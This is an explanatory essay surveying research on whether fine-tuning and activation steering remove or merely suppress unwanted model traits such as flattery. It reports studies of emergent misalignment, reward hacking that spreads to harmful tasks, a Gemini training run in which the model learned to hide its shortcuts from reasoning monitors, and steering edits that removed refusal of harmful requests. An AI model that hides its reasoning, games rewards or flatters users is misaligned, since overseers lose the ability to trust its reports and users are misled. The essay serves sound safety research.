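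None of these methods prevents a model from learning unwanted behavior after pretraining. A model whose pretraining data contained no flattery could still learn to flatter from later training on users' thumbs-up ratings.

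## Fine-tuning as a change of weight

Developers make most corrections to a model's behaviour after pretraining, when they fine-tune it on rewards. One can calculate exactly how an idealised version of this training affects an unwanted tendency. The training reweights the model's possible answers, multiplying the probability of each by a factor that depends on its reward.

### The optimum of reward training

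A model trained only to maximise reward would end up giving the highest-scoring answer to each prompt every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. In practice it makes a model's text less fluent and more repetitive. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for departing from the original model. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to some prompt, and $\pi(y)$ the probability after training. The aim is to maximise

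$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\text{reward}(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} .$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. The constant $\beta > 0$ sets how much it counts.

To find the maximum, define a new set of probabilities

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\, e^{\text{reward}(y)/\beta},$$

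where $Z$ is whatever number makes them add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)} .$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The sum in the second term is the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is smallest when the two are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible result. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of an agent's steps. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

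An exponential is never zero, so every answer that was possible before training is still possible afterwards. Suppose a model flatters in 20% of its replies to people who ask for feedback, all flattering replies receive the same reward, and all candid ones receive $5\beta$ more. The odds of flattery start at 0.25. Training multiplies them by $e^{-5}$, or about 0.0067, which lowers the rate to about 0.17%. Removing the remaining flattery would raise the average reward by $0.0084\beta$ but increase the penalty by $0.0101\beta$, so some flattery remains at the optimum.

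The probabilities of all the flattering replies shrink by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. The change is reversible, like a shift of ranks in ranking theory. A second round of training with the opposite rewards and the corrected model as the new reference would restore the original probabilities exactly.

Korbak and colleagues also describe a target that excludes some outputs. For a dialogue system that must never swear, the target gives every reply with a swear word zero probability and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. A language model can only approach this target, because the function that turns its internal scores into probabilities always gives positive values.

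However, positive probability is weak evidence that a model has kept anything it learned, because even a model that has never seen Korean gives every Korean sentence some tiny probability. The formula describes how often the corrected model flatters, but not how much training it would take to bring the flattery back.

### How real training departs from the formula

Real training may stop well before the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that using an explicit penalty often differs little from stopping training early, when the model has moved a set distance from the original.

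Stopping early can lead to a similar result. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation in which each update changes an answer's probability in proportion to its current probability. If an answer's advantage $a$ over the average stayed constant, then after $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ its probability would be roughly proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{\eta a t}$. This is the same formula with $\eta t$ in place of $1/\beta$, so more steps act like a weaker penalty.

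In practice, training also penalises a rare behaviour unevenly, because it can only penalise answers that the model produces. At a flattery rate of 0.17%, about four in ten batches of 512 replies would contain no flattery.

The reward may also be wrong. Korbak and colleagues take it as given, but developers usually get it from a second model trained to predict which of two texts people prefer. If people prefer mild flattery, the formula makes mildly flattering text more likely.

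### When the context favours the bad behaviour

The 0.17% is an average over ordinary requests. Suppose the model flatters only when it simulates a people-pleaser, one of the personas it learned in pretraining, and is candid when it simulates a critic. A user then writes several needy messages that are 100 times as likely in a conversation with a people-pleaser as with a critic. By Bayes' rule, the odds of flattery rise from 0.0017 to 0.17, so the model flatters about 14% of the time.

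The correction still helps, since the original model would have flattered in 96% of such conversations. But someone who had tested the corrected model only on ordinary requests would underestimate how often it flatters in these conversations by a factor of more than 80.

This calculation assumes that flattery belongs entirely to one persona and that training changed only the odds between the personas, not what each one writes or which contexts trigger it. Real training could break either assumption. Including needy conversations in the training data would not by itself change the figure, because with the same reward gap of $5\beta$ the formula still reduces the 96% to 14%. A developer would have to penalise flattery more heavily in those conversations.

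Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a general result of this kind. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+ ,$$

where $P_-$ behaves badly, $P_+$ behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad part. They score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and assume that the average score of $P_-$ stays at or below some negative number $\gamma$ after any prompt. They also assume that each further sentence written by $P_-$ provides at least a certain average amount of evidence, $s$, that $P_-$ and not $P_+$ wrote it. Then some prompt of length

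$$\frac{1}{s}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, for any $\epsilon > 0$ one chooses.

Since the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, suppression gives little protection against someone who can write long prompts. If $\alpha$ is one in 66 million, $s = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, values within or close to what Wolf and colleagues consider realistic, a prompt of five sentences is enough. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds fewer than two sentences.

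Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta had already fine-tuned to behave well. They trained a copy to show the opposite of agreeableness, then prompted the original with sentences sampled from the copy. The original began to show the same behaviour after roughly three sentences, as the theory predicted, and a standard system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. For the purely pretrained version of the model, the estimate of $s$ was a fifth as large. They conjecture that fine-tuning may make a bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

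The fine-tuned copy is only a proxy for $P_-$, since nobody knows how to extract a component from a model. The assumption that $P_-$ behaves badly after every prompt is also strong. A tendency to flatter that fades when a user asks for frank criticism would not satisfy it. The theorem covers only the model's own output, so a separate filter that blocks bad answers could still work.

The result matters for flattery even when no one is attacking the model, because a person who spends ten messages explaining how much a poem means to them supplies the kind of prompt the theorem describes.

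### Toxic vectors that survived training

The formula and the theorem concern probabilities. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examined what preference training changed inside GPT-2 medium, a small 2019 model that often produced toxic text.

About half of the work in each layer of such a model follows a simple rule. For an internal state $h$, this part of the layer adds up thousands of stored vectors $v_i$:

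$$\text{output} = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = f(h \cdot k_i).$$

Each $v_i$ makes some words more likely and others less likely. The better $h$ matches the $k_i$ paired with $v_i$, the larger the multiplier $m_i$ on $v_i$.

Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using the model's internal state, and it was right 94% of the time. They then collected the 128 stored vectors closest in direction to the probe. Many of these promoted swear words, and one promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Subtracting one of these vectors from the model's state while it wrote lowered the average toxicity of its text from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vectors influenced the output.

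Next they trained the model with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum as penalised reward training, without a separate reward model. They made 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, and training converged after about 6,000 of them. Toxicity fell to 0.208, with little loss of fluency.

The toxic vectors were still there after fine-tuning. Every block of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means an unchanged direction. Many tiny adjustments across the layers moved the internal state $h$ away from the regions that matched the toxic $k_i$, which shrank the multipliers, so the vectors switched on less strongly. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic capability, and they could make the model toxic again by reactivating the vectors.

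Before training, for example, the model's most likely next word after "You are such a piece of" was a swear word. After training, the most likely word was "work", but the same swear word was still the third most likely.

This is close to a direct observation of reweighting, though in an old model and for a trait that depends heavily on vocabulary. GPT-2 also uses those vectors to predict what an angry person on the internet will write next, so destroying them would have made it worse at predicting such text. Larger models have far more ways to represent a trait like flattery, and the experiment does not show whether preference training bypasses those as well.

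### Drift back towards pretraining

If fine-tuning leaves pretrained tendencies in place, later training may bring them back. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports this effect and calls it elasticity. The experiments measured how well a model compresses a dataset, because a model that retains more of what it learned from a dataset can predict it better and encode it in fewer bits. When further training disturbed a model, its compression of each dataset changed in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. The alignment dataset is much smaller than the pretraining dataset, so the model lost what it had learned from alignment much faster. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

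Elasticity resembles entrenchment, with pretrained behaviour more entrenched than fine-tuned behaviour. But a belief can be entrenched because it explains a great deal, while elasticity depends on how much data the model learned a behaviour from. Elasticity also suggests that a developer could entrench a value more deeply by training on much more data about it, a remedy the logic does not suggest. The theory behind elasticity depends on an assumption about how the data is distributed, and the experiments did not follow models through all of pretraining and alignment.

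Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI found contrary evidence in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios, and the improvement spread to domains outside the training and persisted under adversarial pressure. Harmful fine-tuning also eroded the trained traits less than one would expect if alignment were always a thin layer on top of pretraining.

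In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the main experiment with open models. On GPT-OSS-20B, 100 steps of training improved the traits in new domains and made the model more robust when a prompt assigned it a hostile persona. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic training data was not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

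These findings limit the claim about drift but don't refute it. Good training can make a trait hard to dislodge, at least in some models. That would help protect a corrected value, though the same methods would presumably work for a bad trait. A trait that persists under hostile prompts has gained weight, but the competing trait may still be in the network.

### Choosing among characters

In the two-persona calculation, fine-tuning changed the odds between characters. Marks and colleagues, whose persona selection model describes post-training as refining one character, the Assistant, consider a strict version of this idea. In this version, a pretrained model implicitly assigns probabilities to hypotheses about who is writing. Each training example is evidence about the writer, and fine-tuning on an example raises the probability of the characters most likely to have written it.

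On this account, what a model learns from an example depends on what the example implies about its author. Marks and colleagues discuss a developer who wants a model to keep its system prompt secret. Training the model to say that it has no system prompt teaches it to be the sort of character that lies, so it would be safer to train it to say that it cannot share the prompt. Correcting flattery could have similar side effects, since examples in which the Assistant harshly criticises a beginner's poem might teach cruelty instead of candour.

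Several findings support the idea that fine-tuning draws on characters the model already has. Tools that break a pretrained model's activations into interpretable features usually still work after post-training, which suggests that the features keep their meaning. Lu and colleagues found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

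Marks and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability tools may find reused features more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence for reuse look stronger than it is.

### Emergent misalignment and its reversal

The clearest test of the persona account came from an unexpected generalisation. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

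The sort of person who writes insecure code might also wish to harm humans, even though the code itself doesn't imply such a wish. In Marks and colleagues' account, examples of insecure code are evidence against a competent, ethical assistant and for a malicious one, so fine-tuning on them gives the malicious character more weight in every context.

A variation on the experiment supports this explanation. If the user in each training example asks for insecure code, for example, for a security class, the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. This technique is called inoculation prompting. The answers are the same in both versions and differ only in what they imply about the assistant.

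Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o and found a feature, which they named the "toxic persona", that became more active in the misaligned models. It also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening the feature produced misaligned behaviour, and weakening it suppressed that behaviour. Fine-tuning had apparently strengthened a character that the model had already learned.

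They also found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour, so the bad training had not erased the model's good tendencies. This result nearly measures the cost ratio $r$ for a value, although the value is a good one and the "correction" was harmful. Teaching a base model to be a helpful, honest assistant usually takes far more than a few hundred examples, but the exact ratio is unknown.

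The ease of the reversal is only partly reassuring, because if a few hundred examples can move the weight back to the Assistant, the malicious character has probably survived too. One could check by repeating the insecure-code training on the restored model. If it turned malicious after many fewer examples than the original model needed, some effect of the first insecure-code training would have survived the repair.

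Training a model on a mildly harmful behaviour can also make it more likely to show seriously harmful versions of that behaviour. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes models trained to exploit flaws in how a task is scored (reward hacking), but only on tasks where this did minor harm. On tasks where reward hacking did serious harm, their rate of successful hacking rose from 28% to 78%. All the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, so the models may have learned a pattern shared by the tasks as much as a character trait.

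Fine-tuning sometimes corrects a fault only in situations like those used in training, even when the fault has spread to others. When models at Anthropic learned to cheat on real coding tasks, they also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. Safety training on chat-style prompts made them behave well in chat-style tests, but they still misbehaved when working as agents, a problem that tests of conversation alone would have missed.

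### How much the characters explain

Taken literally, the persona account predicts faster learning than anyone has observed. Suppose the malicious character starts with odds of one in a million and is ten times as likely as the Assistant to write each insecure snippet. Ideal Bayesian updating would make the two equally likely after six examples, yet Betley and colleagues used 6,000. Gradient descent changes the weights a little at a time, so the comparison with Bayesian updating is at best approximate. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict version of the persona account somewhat too strong for the evidence.

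They leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. At one extreme, the network is like a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters in the simulation. At the other, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. In between, training might add a simple mechanism that chooses which character to show, such as whichever one keeps the user engaged. That mechanism could steer the model towards engagement even if none of the characters cared about it.

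In one experiment, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message, written as if by a user, that promised an attractive task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variations, the pretrained version of the model produced the two about equally often. Post-training had therefore created a preference that appears outside the Assistant's own lines. They do not think this settles the question, since each of the views can explain it.

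Correcting the Assistant character is enough to correct a model's values if every disposition belongs to that character. If some dispositions belong to a mechanism that selects characters, the model could still flatter users by presenting another character, even if the Assistant is candid whenever it appears.

The strict version also requires that fine-tuning teaches the model nothing new, and the evidence on this is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining, but Donoway and colleagues found that small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

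*How does reinforcement learning affect models* argues that strong reinforcement learning does more than choose among characters. Enough of it can make a model's written reasoning harder for people to read, which would be unexpected if training only favoured one human-like character over another. Marks and colleagues expect that much heavier post-training could weaken their account, but by the end of 2025, after a year in which post-training grew substantially, they had not found the account less useful.

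In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) proposes a way to describe reweighting without assuming that what is reweighted resembles a person. A cognitive pattern is any computation inside the model that influences its actions, and training gives some patterns more influence and others less. This account is less specific than the persona account, which predicts that insecure code and hostility to humans will rise together. The pattern account predicts this only if one already knows which patterns are linked.

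### Why some traits spread in training

Training can also increase a trait that nobody meant to reward. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's answers have some trait, and these answers earn on average $\Delta$ more than the rest. If each answer's probability changes in proportion to its current size, the share changes at each step by about

$$\eta\, p\,(1-p)\,\Delta .$$

A trait such as a flattering tone will spread if it tends to accompany good answers, even if it did not cause their higher reward. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.0099 when the trait appears in 1% of answers and 0.25 when it appears in half, so the same advantage changes the trait's frequency about 25 times as fast in the second case. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer" and uses it to argue that a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning help determine what the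 training amplifies.

Correcting a model early therefore has an advantage. Reducing flattery from 20% to 0.17% before reinforcement learning starts would slow its return, even if later training slightly favours it. Flattery would still return, because the rare flattering answers would receive more reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 2026) formalises this reasoning. Its Trait Selection Decomposition measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the researchers verified it on several training set-ups. It is meant to help developers find which pressure spreads a bad trait, so that they can change that pressure instead of punishing the trait wherever it appears.

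The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across many environments. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in all of them, while a trick for one kind of coding task earns reward only on that kind of task. In a simpler mathematical model, *Physics of RL* likewise finds that reward-seeking can start very rare and still dominate if the training is diverse enough. Flattery may be another strategy that works across many environments, since it can raise the score wherever a person, or a model trained on people's preferences, does the grading.

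The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI had earlier taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training more often did what the grader rewarded. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, found no such effect when running the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore does not produce reward-seeking in every model, whatever caused it in o3.

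### A penalty that moved the shortcuts out of sight

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Developers read this reasoning, the text a model produces while working on a problem, to find out what the model is doing.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

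If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those signs, the ones the model didn't mention became about four times as common, while the ones it discussed openly fell by only about a tenth. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning. In that run the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less often. The run was small, and none of Google's released models came from it.

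The reward formula would predict this. A silent shortcut and an open one solve the task equally well, but only the open one risks the penalty. Going from 11.2% to 36.4% requires a reward gap of just $1.5\beta$ between them. The training reweighted two ways of taking a shortcut and left the overall tendency to take shortcuts intact or slightly stronger.

Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer could easily make the same mistake with flattery. If the developer penalised every reply whose reasoning mentioned that the user hoped for praise, the model could learn to leave out the remark and praise the user anyway.

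## Steering a model's internal activations

In Google's run, the penalty changed what the model wrote about its shortcuts, but the model kept taking them. Steering acts directly on the activations rather than through the text, so a developer first needs a direction that tracks the trait.

### Finding a direction

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to find a direction for sycophancy. The model answers the same questions under two system prompts, one that encourages sycophancy and one that only asks it to be helpful. Researchers then subtract the average activations of one set of answers from those of the other:

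$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x).$$

Here $D^+$ contains the answers with the trait, $D^-$ those without it, and $h(x)$ is the activation vector at one layer. Dividing $v$ by its length gives a direction $d$ of length 1.

Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If activations average (5, 0) for flattering replies and (1, 0) for candid ones, the difference is (4, 0), and scaling it to length 1 gives the direction (1, 0).

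Each layer has its own direction, so researchers also have to choose where to steer and how strongly. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) try many combinations of layer and strength and keep the one that works best on held-out examples. Their standard procedure rejects any combination that changes the model's answers to ordinary instructions too much.

An average can hide disagreement among the examples. If two pairs of replies differ by (4, 1) and (4, −1), their average difference has the direction (1, 0). Pairs that differ by (4, 8) and (4, −8) give the same direction, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with it, compared with 0.97 for the first two. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that this kind of agreement predicts whether steering will work. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*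 (2026) notes that success also varies with the concept, prompt wording, dataset and layer.

This problem could easily arise with flattery. Vennemeyer and colleagues found nearly orthogonal directions for praise and for agreement with false claims, so examples that mixed the two might produce a direction that represents neither well.

### Adding, scaling and projecting out

Suppose a reply has the state $h = (3, 4)$. Its component along $d = (1, 0)$ is $d^\top h = 3$. The table shows three ways to reduce flattery and includes a second, more flattering state for comparison.

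| Operation | Formula | Result for (3, 4) | Result for (7, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding −2 | $h - 2d$ | (1, 4) | (5, 4) |
| Halving the component | $h - 0.5\,d(d^\top h)$ | (1.5, 4) | (3.5, 4) |
| Projecting out | $h - d(d^\top h)$ | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |

Adding and halving are forms of reweighting. The two states stay different, and adding 2 or doubling the component restores them exactly. Projecting out erases the component. Both states end up at (0, 4), so you can't tell from the result which began at 3 and which at 7. The flattening operation in ranking theory destroyed the difference between two worlds in the same way.

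But projection erases only a number computed for one reply. It doesn't change the weights that produced that number, and flattery returns when someone switches the steering off. Restoring the flattery takes no training, so the ratio $r$ is zero.

The operations also treat a reply with no flattery component differently. Adding −2 turns (0, 4) into (−2, 4), which might make the model needlessly harsh, while halving leaves the state unchanged. Zero isn't necessarily the neutral value either, since candid replies in the example average 1. One method that Siu and colleagues tested therefore replaces the component with its average over the examples without the trait, which would turn both states in the table into (1, 4).

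*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested whether an added vector quickly sets off a change that sustains itself. The experimenters added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector removed the effect unless they did so late in the network, at about layer 18 or beyond. So for most of the network's depth, the effect depended on the added vector still being there.

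### The thin line between steering and editing

A linear layer multiplies its input $z$ by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a fixed vector $b$, the bias. Adding $m$ times a direction to the output gives

$$Wz + b + m d = Wz + (b + m d).$$

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) points out that adding $md$ is the same as changing the bias $b$. A developer could store $b + md$ in the model and get identical behaviour without intervening at run time.

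Projection can go into the weights too. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, use the edit

$$W' = W - d\,d^\top W .$$

With $d = (1, 0)$, this sets the top row of a two-row matrix to zero, and halving the component halves that row. Any bias needs the same change. Glass and colleagues write that a constant addition "cannot be absorbed into weights". This is true of the weight matrices, but a bias can absorb it. Many language models have no biases in these layers, so a developer might have to add them.

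Steering therefore leaves the weights unchanged only if the developer applies it at run time. If the developer builds it into the weights, doubling a halved row restores it, but a zeroed row can be recovered only from a copy of the original or by retraining the model.

Restoring a changed bias can recover a suppressed feature, depending on what else training changed. *Hidden not Deleted* trained small networks to stop reporting one feature of their input, then restored only that feature's original bias, a single number. Detection of the feature rose from 0.505 to 0.815, where 0.5 is chance. When training could also change the layer that formed the internal representation, restoring the bias had no effect (0.501).

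In Xu and colleagues' notation, fine-tuning changes the activations by $\Delta W\,h + \Delta b$, which depends on the input, while a fixed steering vector makes the same change for every input. A vector that reduces praise would reduce it as much for a nervous beginner as for a dangerous surgical plan. More elaborate methods, such as those in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), let the steering depend on the input and so come closer to fine-tuning.

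Xu and colleagues also compared what the methods do to a model's answers. They took matched pairs of answers, one showing a trait and one showing its opposite, and measured the log-odds

$$\log \frac{P(\text{answer with the trait})}{P(\text{answer without it})} .$$

For both steering and weight changes, the log-odds changed in proportion to the strength $m$ at low strengths and levelled off at higher ones. The idealised reward training described earlier also shifts log-odds, by the reward gap divided by $\beta$. At low strengths, steering therefore reweights answers in much the same way as reward training.

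Strong interventions of every kind made answers less coherent. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens because the interventions push the activations outside the region that later layers learned to handle.

The effect of steering depended heavily on how the vector was found. On a personality test where two models each scored 50% without steering, difference-of-means vectors raised the scores only to 53% and 55%. Vectors found by gradient descent raised both to 97%, while updating the weights with the same training objective gave 100% and 97%. On such a narrow task, adding a single vector can work nearly as well as updating the weights, but averaging examples may not find that vector.

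### What a projection leaves behind

Suppose the second number in the example is 4 or −4 in flattering replies and 0 in candid ones. It averages 0 in both groups, so it doesn't affect the difference of means. After projection the state (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), and the 4 still identifies the reply as flattering. A linear classifier would not detect this pattern, but a later layer could use it because networks also compute nonlinear functions.

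Concept erasure, the removal of a concept from a model's internal representations, has a stricter aim. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) writes it as $I(Z; A) \approx 0$, where $Z$ is the edited representation, $A$ the concept and $I$ mutual information. Deeb and Roger's condition for complete unlearning has the same form but applies to the weights. A representation could meet the erasure condition at one layer while the weights still held everything needed to compute the concept elsewhere.

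Well-known methods such as LEACE target only information that a linear classifier can detect, according to *MANCE* (2026), while other methods target information it would miss. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that a concept became steadily harder to recover as its method removed more dimensions, so removing one direction may be far from enough.

Removing more dimensions also risks removing more of other features. If the directions for two features have cosine similarity $\rho$, projecting out one leaves a share $1 - \rho^2$ of the other's squared length. That is 64% when $\rho$ is 0.6, and nothing when the features use opposite ends of the same axis ($\rho = -1$). When *Hidden not Deleted* projected out one of two such opposite features, the network's error on the other more than doubled.

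### Behaviour that returns around the edit

Glass and colleagues tested how long steering lasts once it is in the weights. They edited five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, weakening or removing the direction for refusing harmful requests. They amplified a direction for brevity in separate copies. Then they trained the models further on ordinary data. The table gives averages over the five models.

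| | Harmful requests refused | Length of answers, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 90% | 107.8 |
| After the edit | 6% | 60.7 |
| After further training on example answers | 61% | 68.6 |
| After further training on rewards | 7% | 59.4 |

Training on example answers undid an average of 69% of the effect on refusal, although only about 0.1% of the examples were refusals. The reward training used different data, so the last two rows don't show that one method preserves the effect better than the other. The effect on brevity lasted better on average, probably because little in the data worked against it.

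Further training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit to the weights, even in models that had started refusing again. These models must have been refusing through another mechanism, though Glass and colleagues did not trace it or establish whether it already existed. This is strong evidence that removing a direction can fall well short of erasing the behaviour it controls.

In the three Llama models, the edit projected the direction out completely, and between 38% and 56% of the effect on refusal remained. In the other two models, the edit only partly suppressed the direction, and one kept 15% of the effect while the other kept none. Complete projection may make the effect last longer, but the models also differed in other ways.

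Refusal is a behaviour developers usually want, but an edit against flattery could fail in the same way. Checking the weights for the edit would not reveal the failure, so the developer would have to retest the model's behaviour after each round of training. A developer who steers at run time can instead compute a new direction after each update.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues published an Anthropic method that automatically finds a trait's direction from a plain-language description of the trait. They called these directions persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two uses for them. A developer can monitor a trait by tracking the activations' component along its vector. If fine-tuning has introduced a trait, the developer can suppress it by subtracting a multiple of the vector from the activations while the model runs.

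In a third use, preventative steering, the developer adds the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested this independently on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Shifting the Gradient*. They fine-tuned the model on answers that an "evil" persona might give, such as advice to manipulate people, and had another model score the results from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.3 when the vector was added during training. On milder data, adding the vector lowered the score from 34.3 to 1.3.

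A random vector of the same length prevented almost nothing, so the model had not just learned to associate the bad behaviour with any disturbance to its activations. The method worked less well for some traits, lowering sycophancy from 94.1 to 56.2 at a somewhat lower strength, and hallucination (inventing facts) only from 99.3 to 86.0.

Steering also interfered with harmless learning. When every "evil" answer in the training data was in capital letters, the unsteered model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, but the steered model wrote only 50.8%. Stronger steering almost completely blocked both the "evil" trait and the capitals.

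Adding the vector made the training answers easier to predict at low strengths, but harder to predict at the strength used in the main experiment. The second result doesn't fit the common explanation that the vector supplies the trait and leaves less for the weights to learn. Suppose a model's component along the vector is 1 and fitting the data requires 5. Adding 2 raises the component to 3, so training has to supply only 2 more instead of 4, which should make the answers easier to predict.

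Grant and colleagues found that at this strength the vector added more of the trait than was needed to fit the data, so training reduced the model's own component along the vector. In the example, adding 6 would raise the component to 7, training would lower it by 2 to fit the data, and removing the vector would leave the model at −1, below where it started. The real model's activations along the vector also ended up lower than before training, while those of the undefended model ended up higher.

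This also explains why the method can reduce a trait the model already has. Grant and colleagues took a model that had learned the "evil" persona and trained it further on the same data. Adding the vector during this training left its score 61 points lower than training without it. Inoculation prompting, which uses a prompt instead of a vector, had prevented the trait about as well in a fresh model but lowered the score of the already "evil" model by only 0.7 points. It did somewhat better on milder data with a single fixed prompt.

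In another experiment, they changed the training signal. Reversing its component along the vector at every layer kept the trait score at 0.5, compared with 90.0 in normal training. Deleting that component only lowered the score to 89.6, so the model could learn the trait almost as well through other directions.

### Removing concepts during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning does the opposite, projecting out unwanted directions during training. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, applied it to the emergent misalignment that comes from training on insecure code. They proceeded as follows:

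1. Fine-tune a model on the insecure code and find the main directions in which its activations have changed.
2. Read the texts that score highest and lowest on each direction, and select directions that represent misaligned concepts. Some responded to text about violence, illegal activities or secrets.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the same code with the selected directions projected out of both the activations and the training signal.
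4. Run the new model normally, with no projection.

Projecting out directions the researchers had selected reduced misaligned answers 18-fold in a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 6-fold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Both models could still write insecure code. Models trained on fewer examples were more misaligned at the same level of code vulnerability, so the method did more than limit how much the models learned. Projecting out random directions helped less.

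This seems to conflict with Grant and colleagues' finding that a model learned the "evil" persona even without a training signal along its vector, but the difference may lie in the data. A model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious, so it can still fit those examples when the malicious route is blocked. If the examples are themselves malicious, the model can't fit them without the trait. kh4dien and colleagues also removed several directions, from both the activations and the training signal.

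The projection applies only during training, so it keeps the concepts from gaining influence without erasing them. The finished model can still use them to recognise malicious text. Keeping the concept would be an advantage when correcting flattery, provided the model could fit the training data without it.

kh4dien and colleagues warn that a model might find ways around the projection or generalise badly in some other way. The method also takes a good deal of manual work. They expect that adding examples of good behaviour would work better against emergent misalignment, and recommend their approach for cases where developers can't supply such examples.

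### Side effects

Steering one behaviour often changes others. Siu and colleagues measured this in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using five steering methods and 18 datasets. They steered the models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less social bias, then tested everything else. They summarise the unintended changes as

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i^{\text{steered}} - y_i\big)^2},$$

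where $y_i$ is the unsteered model's score on dataset $i$ and $n$ is the number of datasets outside the target. Squaring gives large changes extra weight. The table shows the result in percentage points.

| Purpose of steering | Social behaviours | Everyday moral judgement | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less refusal | 12.9 | 9.7 | 0.9 |
| Less hallucination | 4.2 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| Less bias | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

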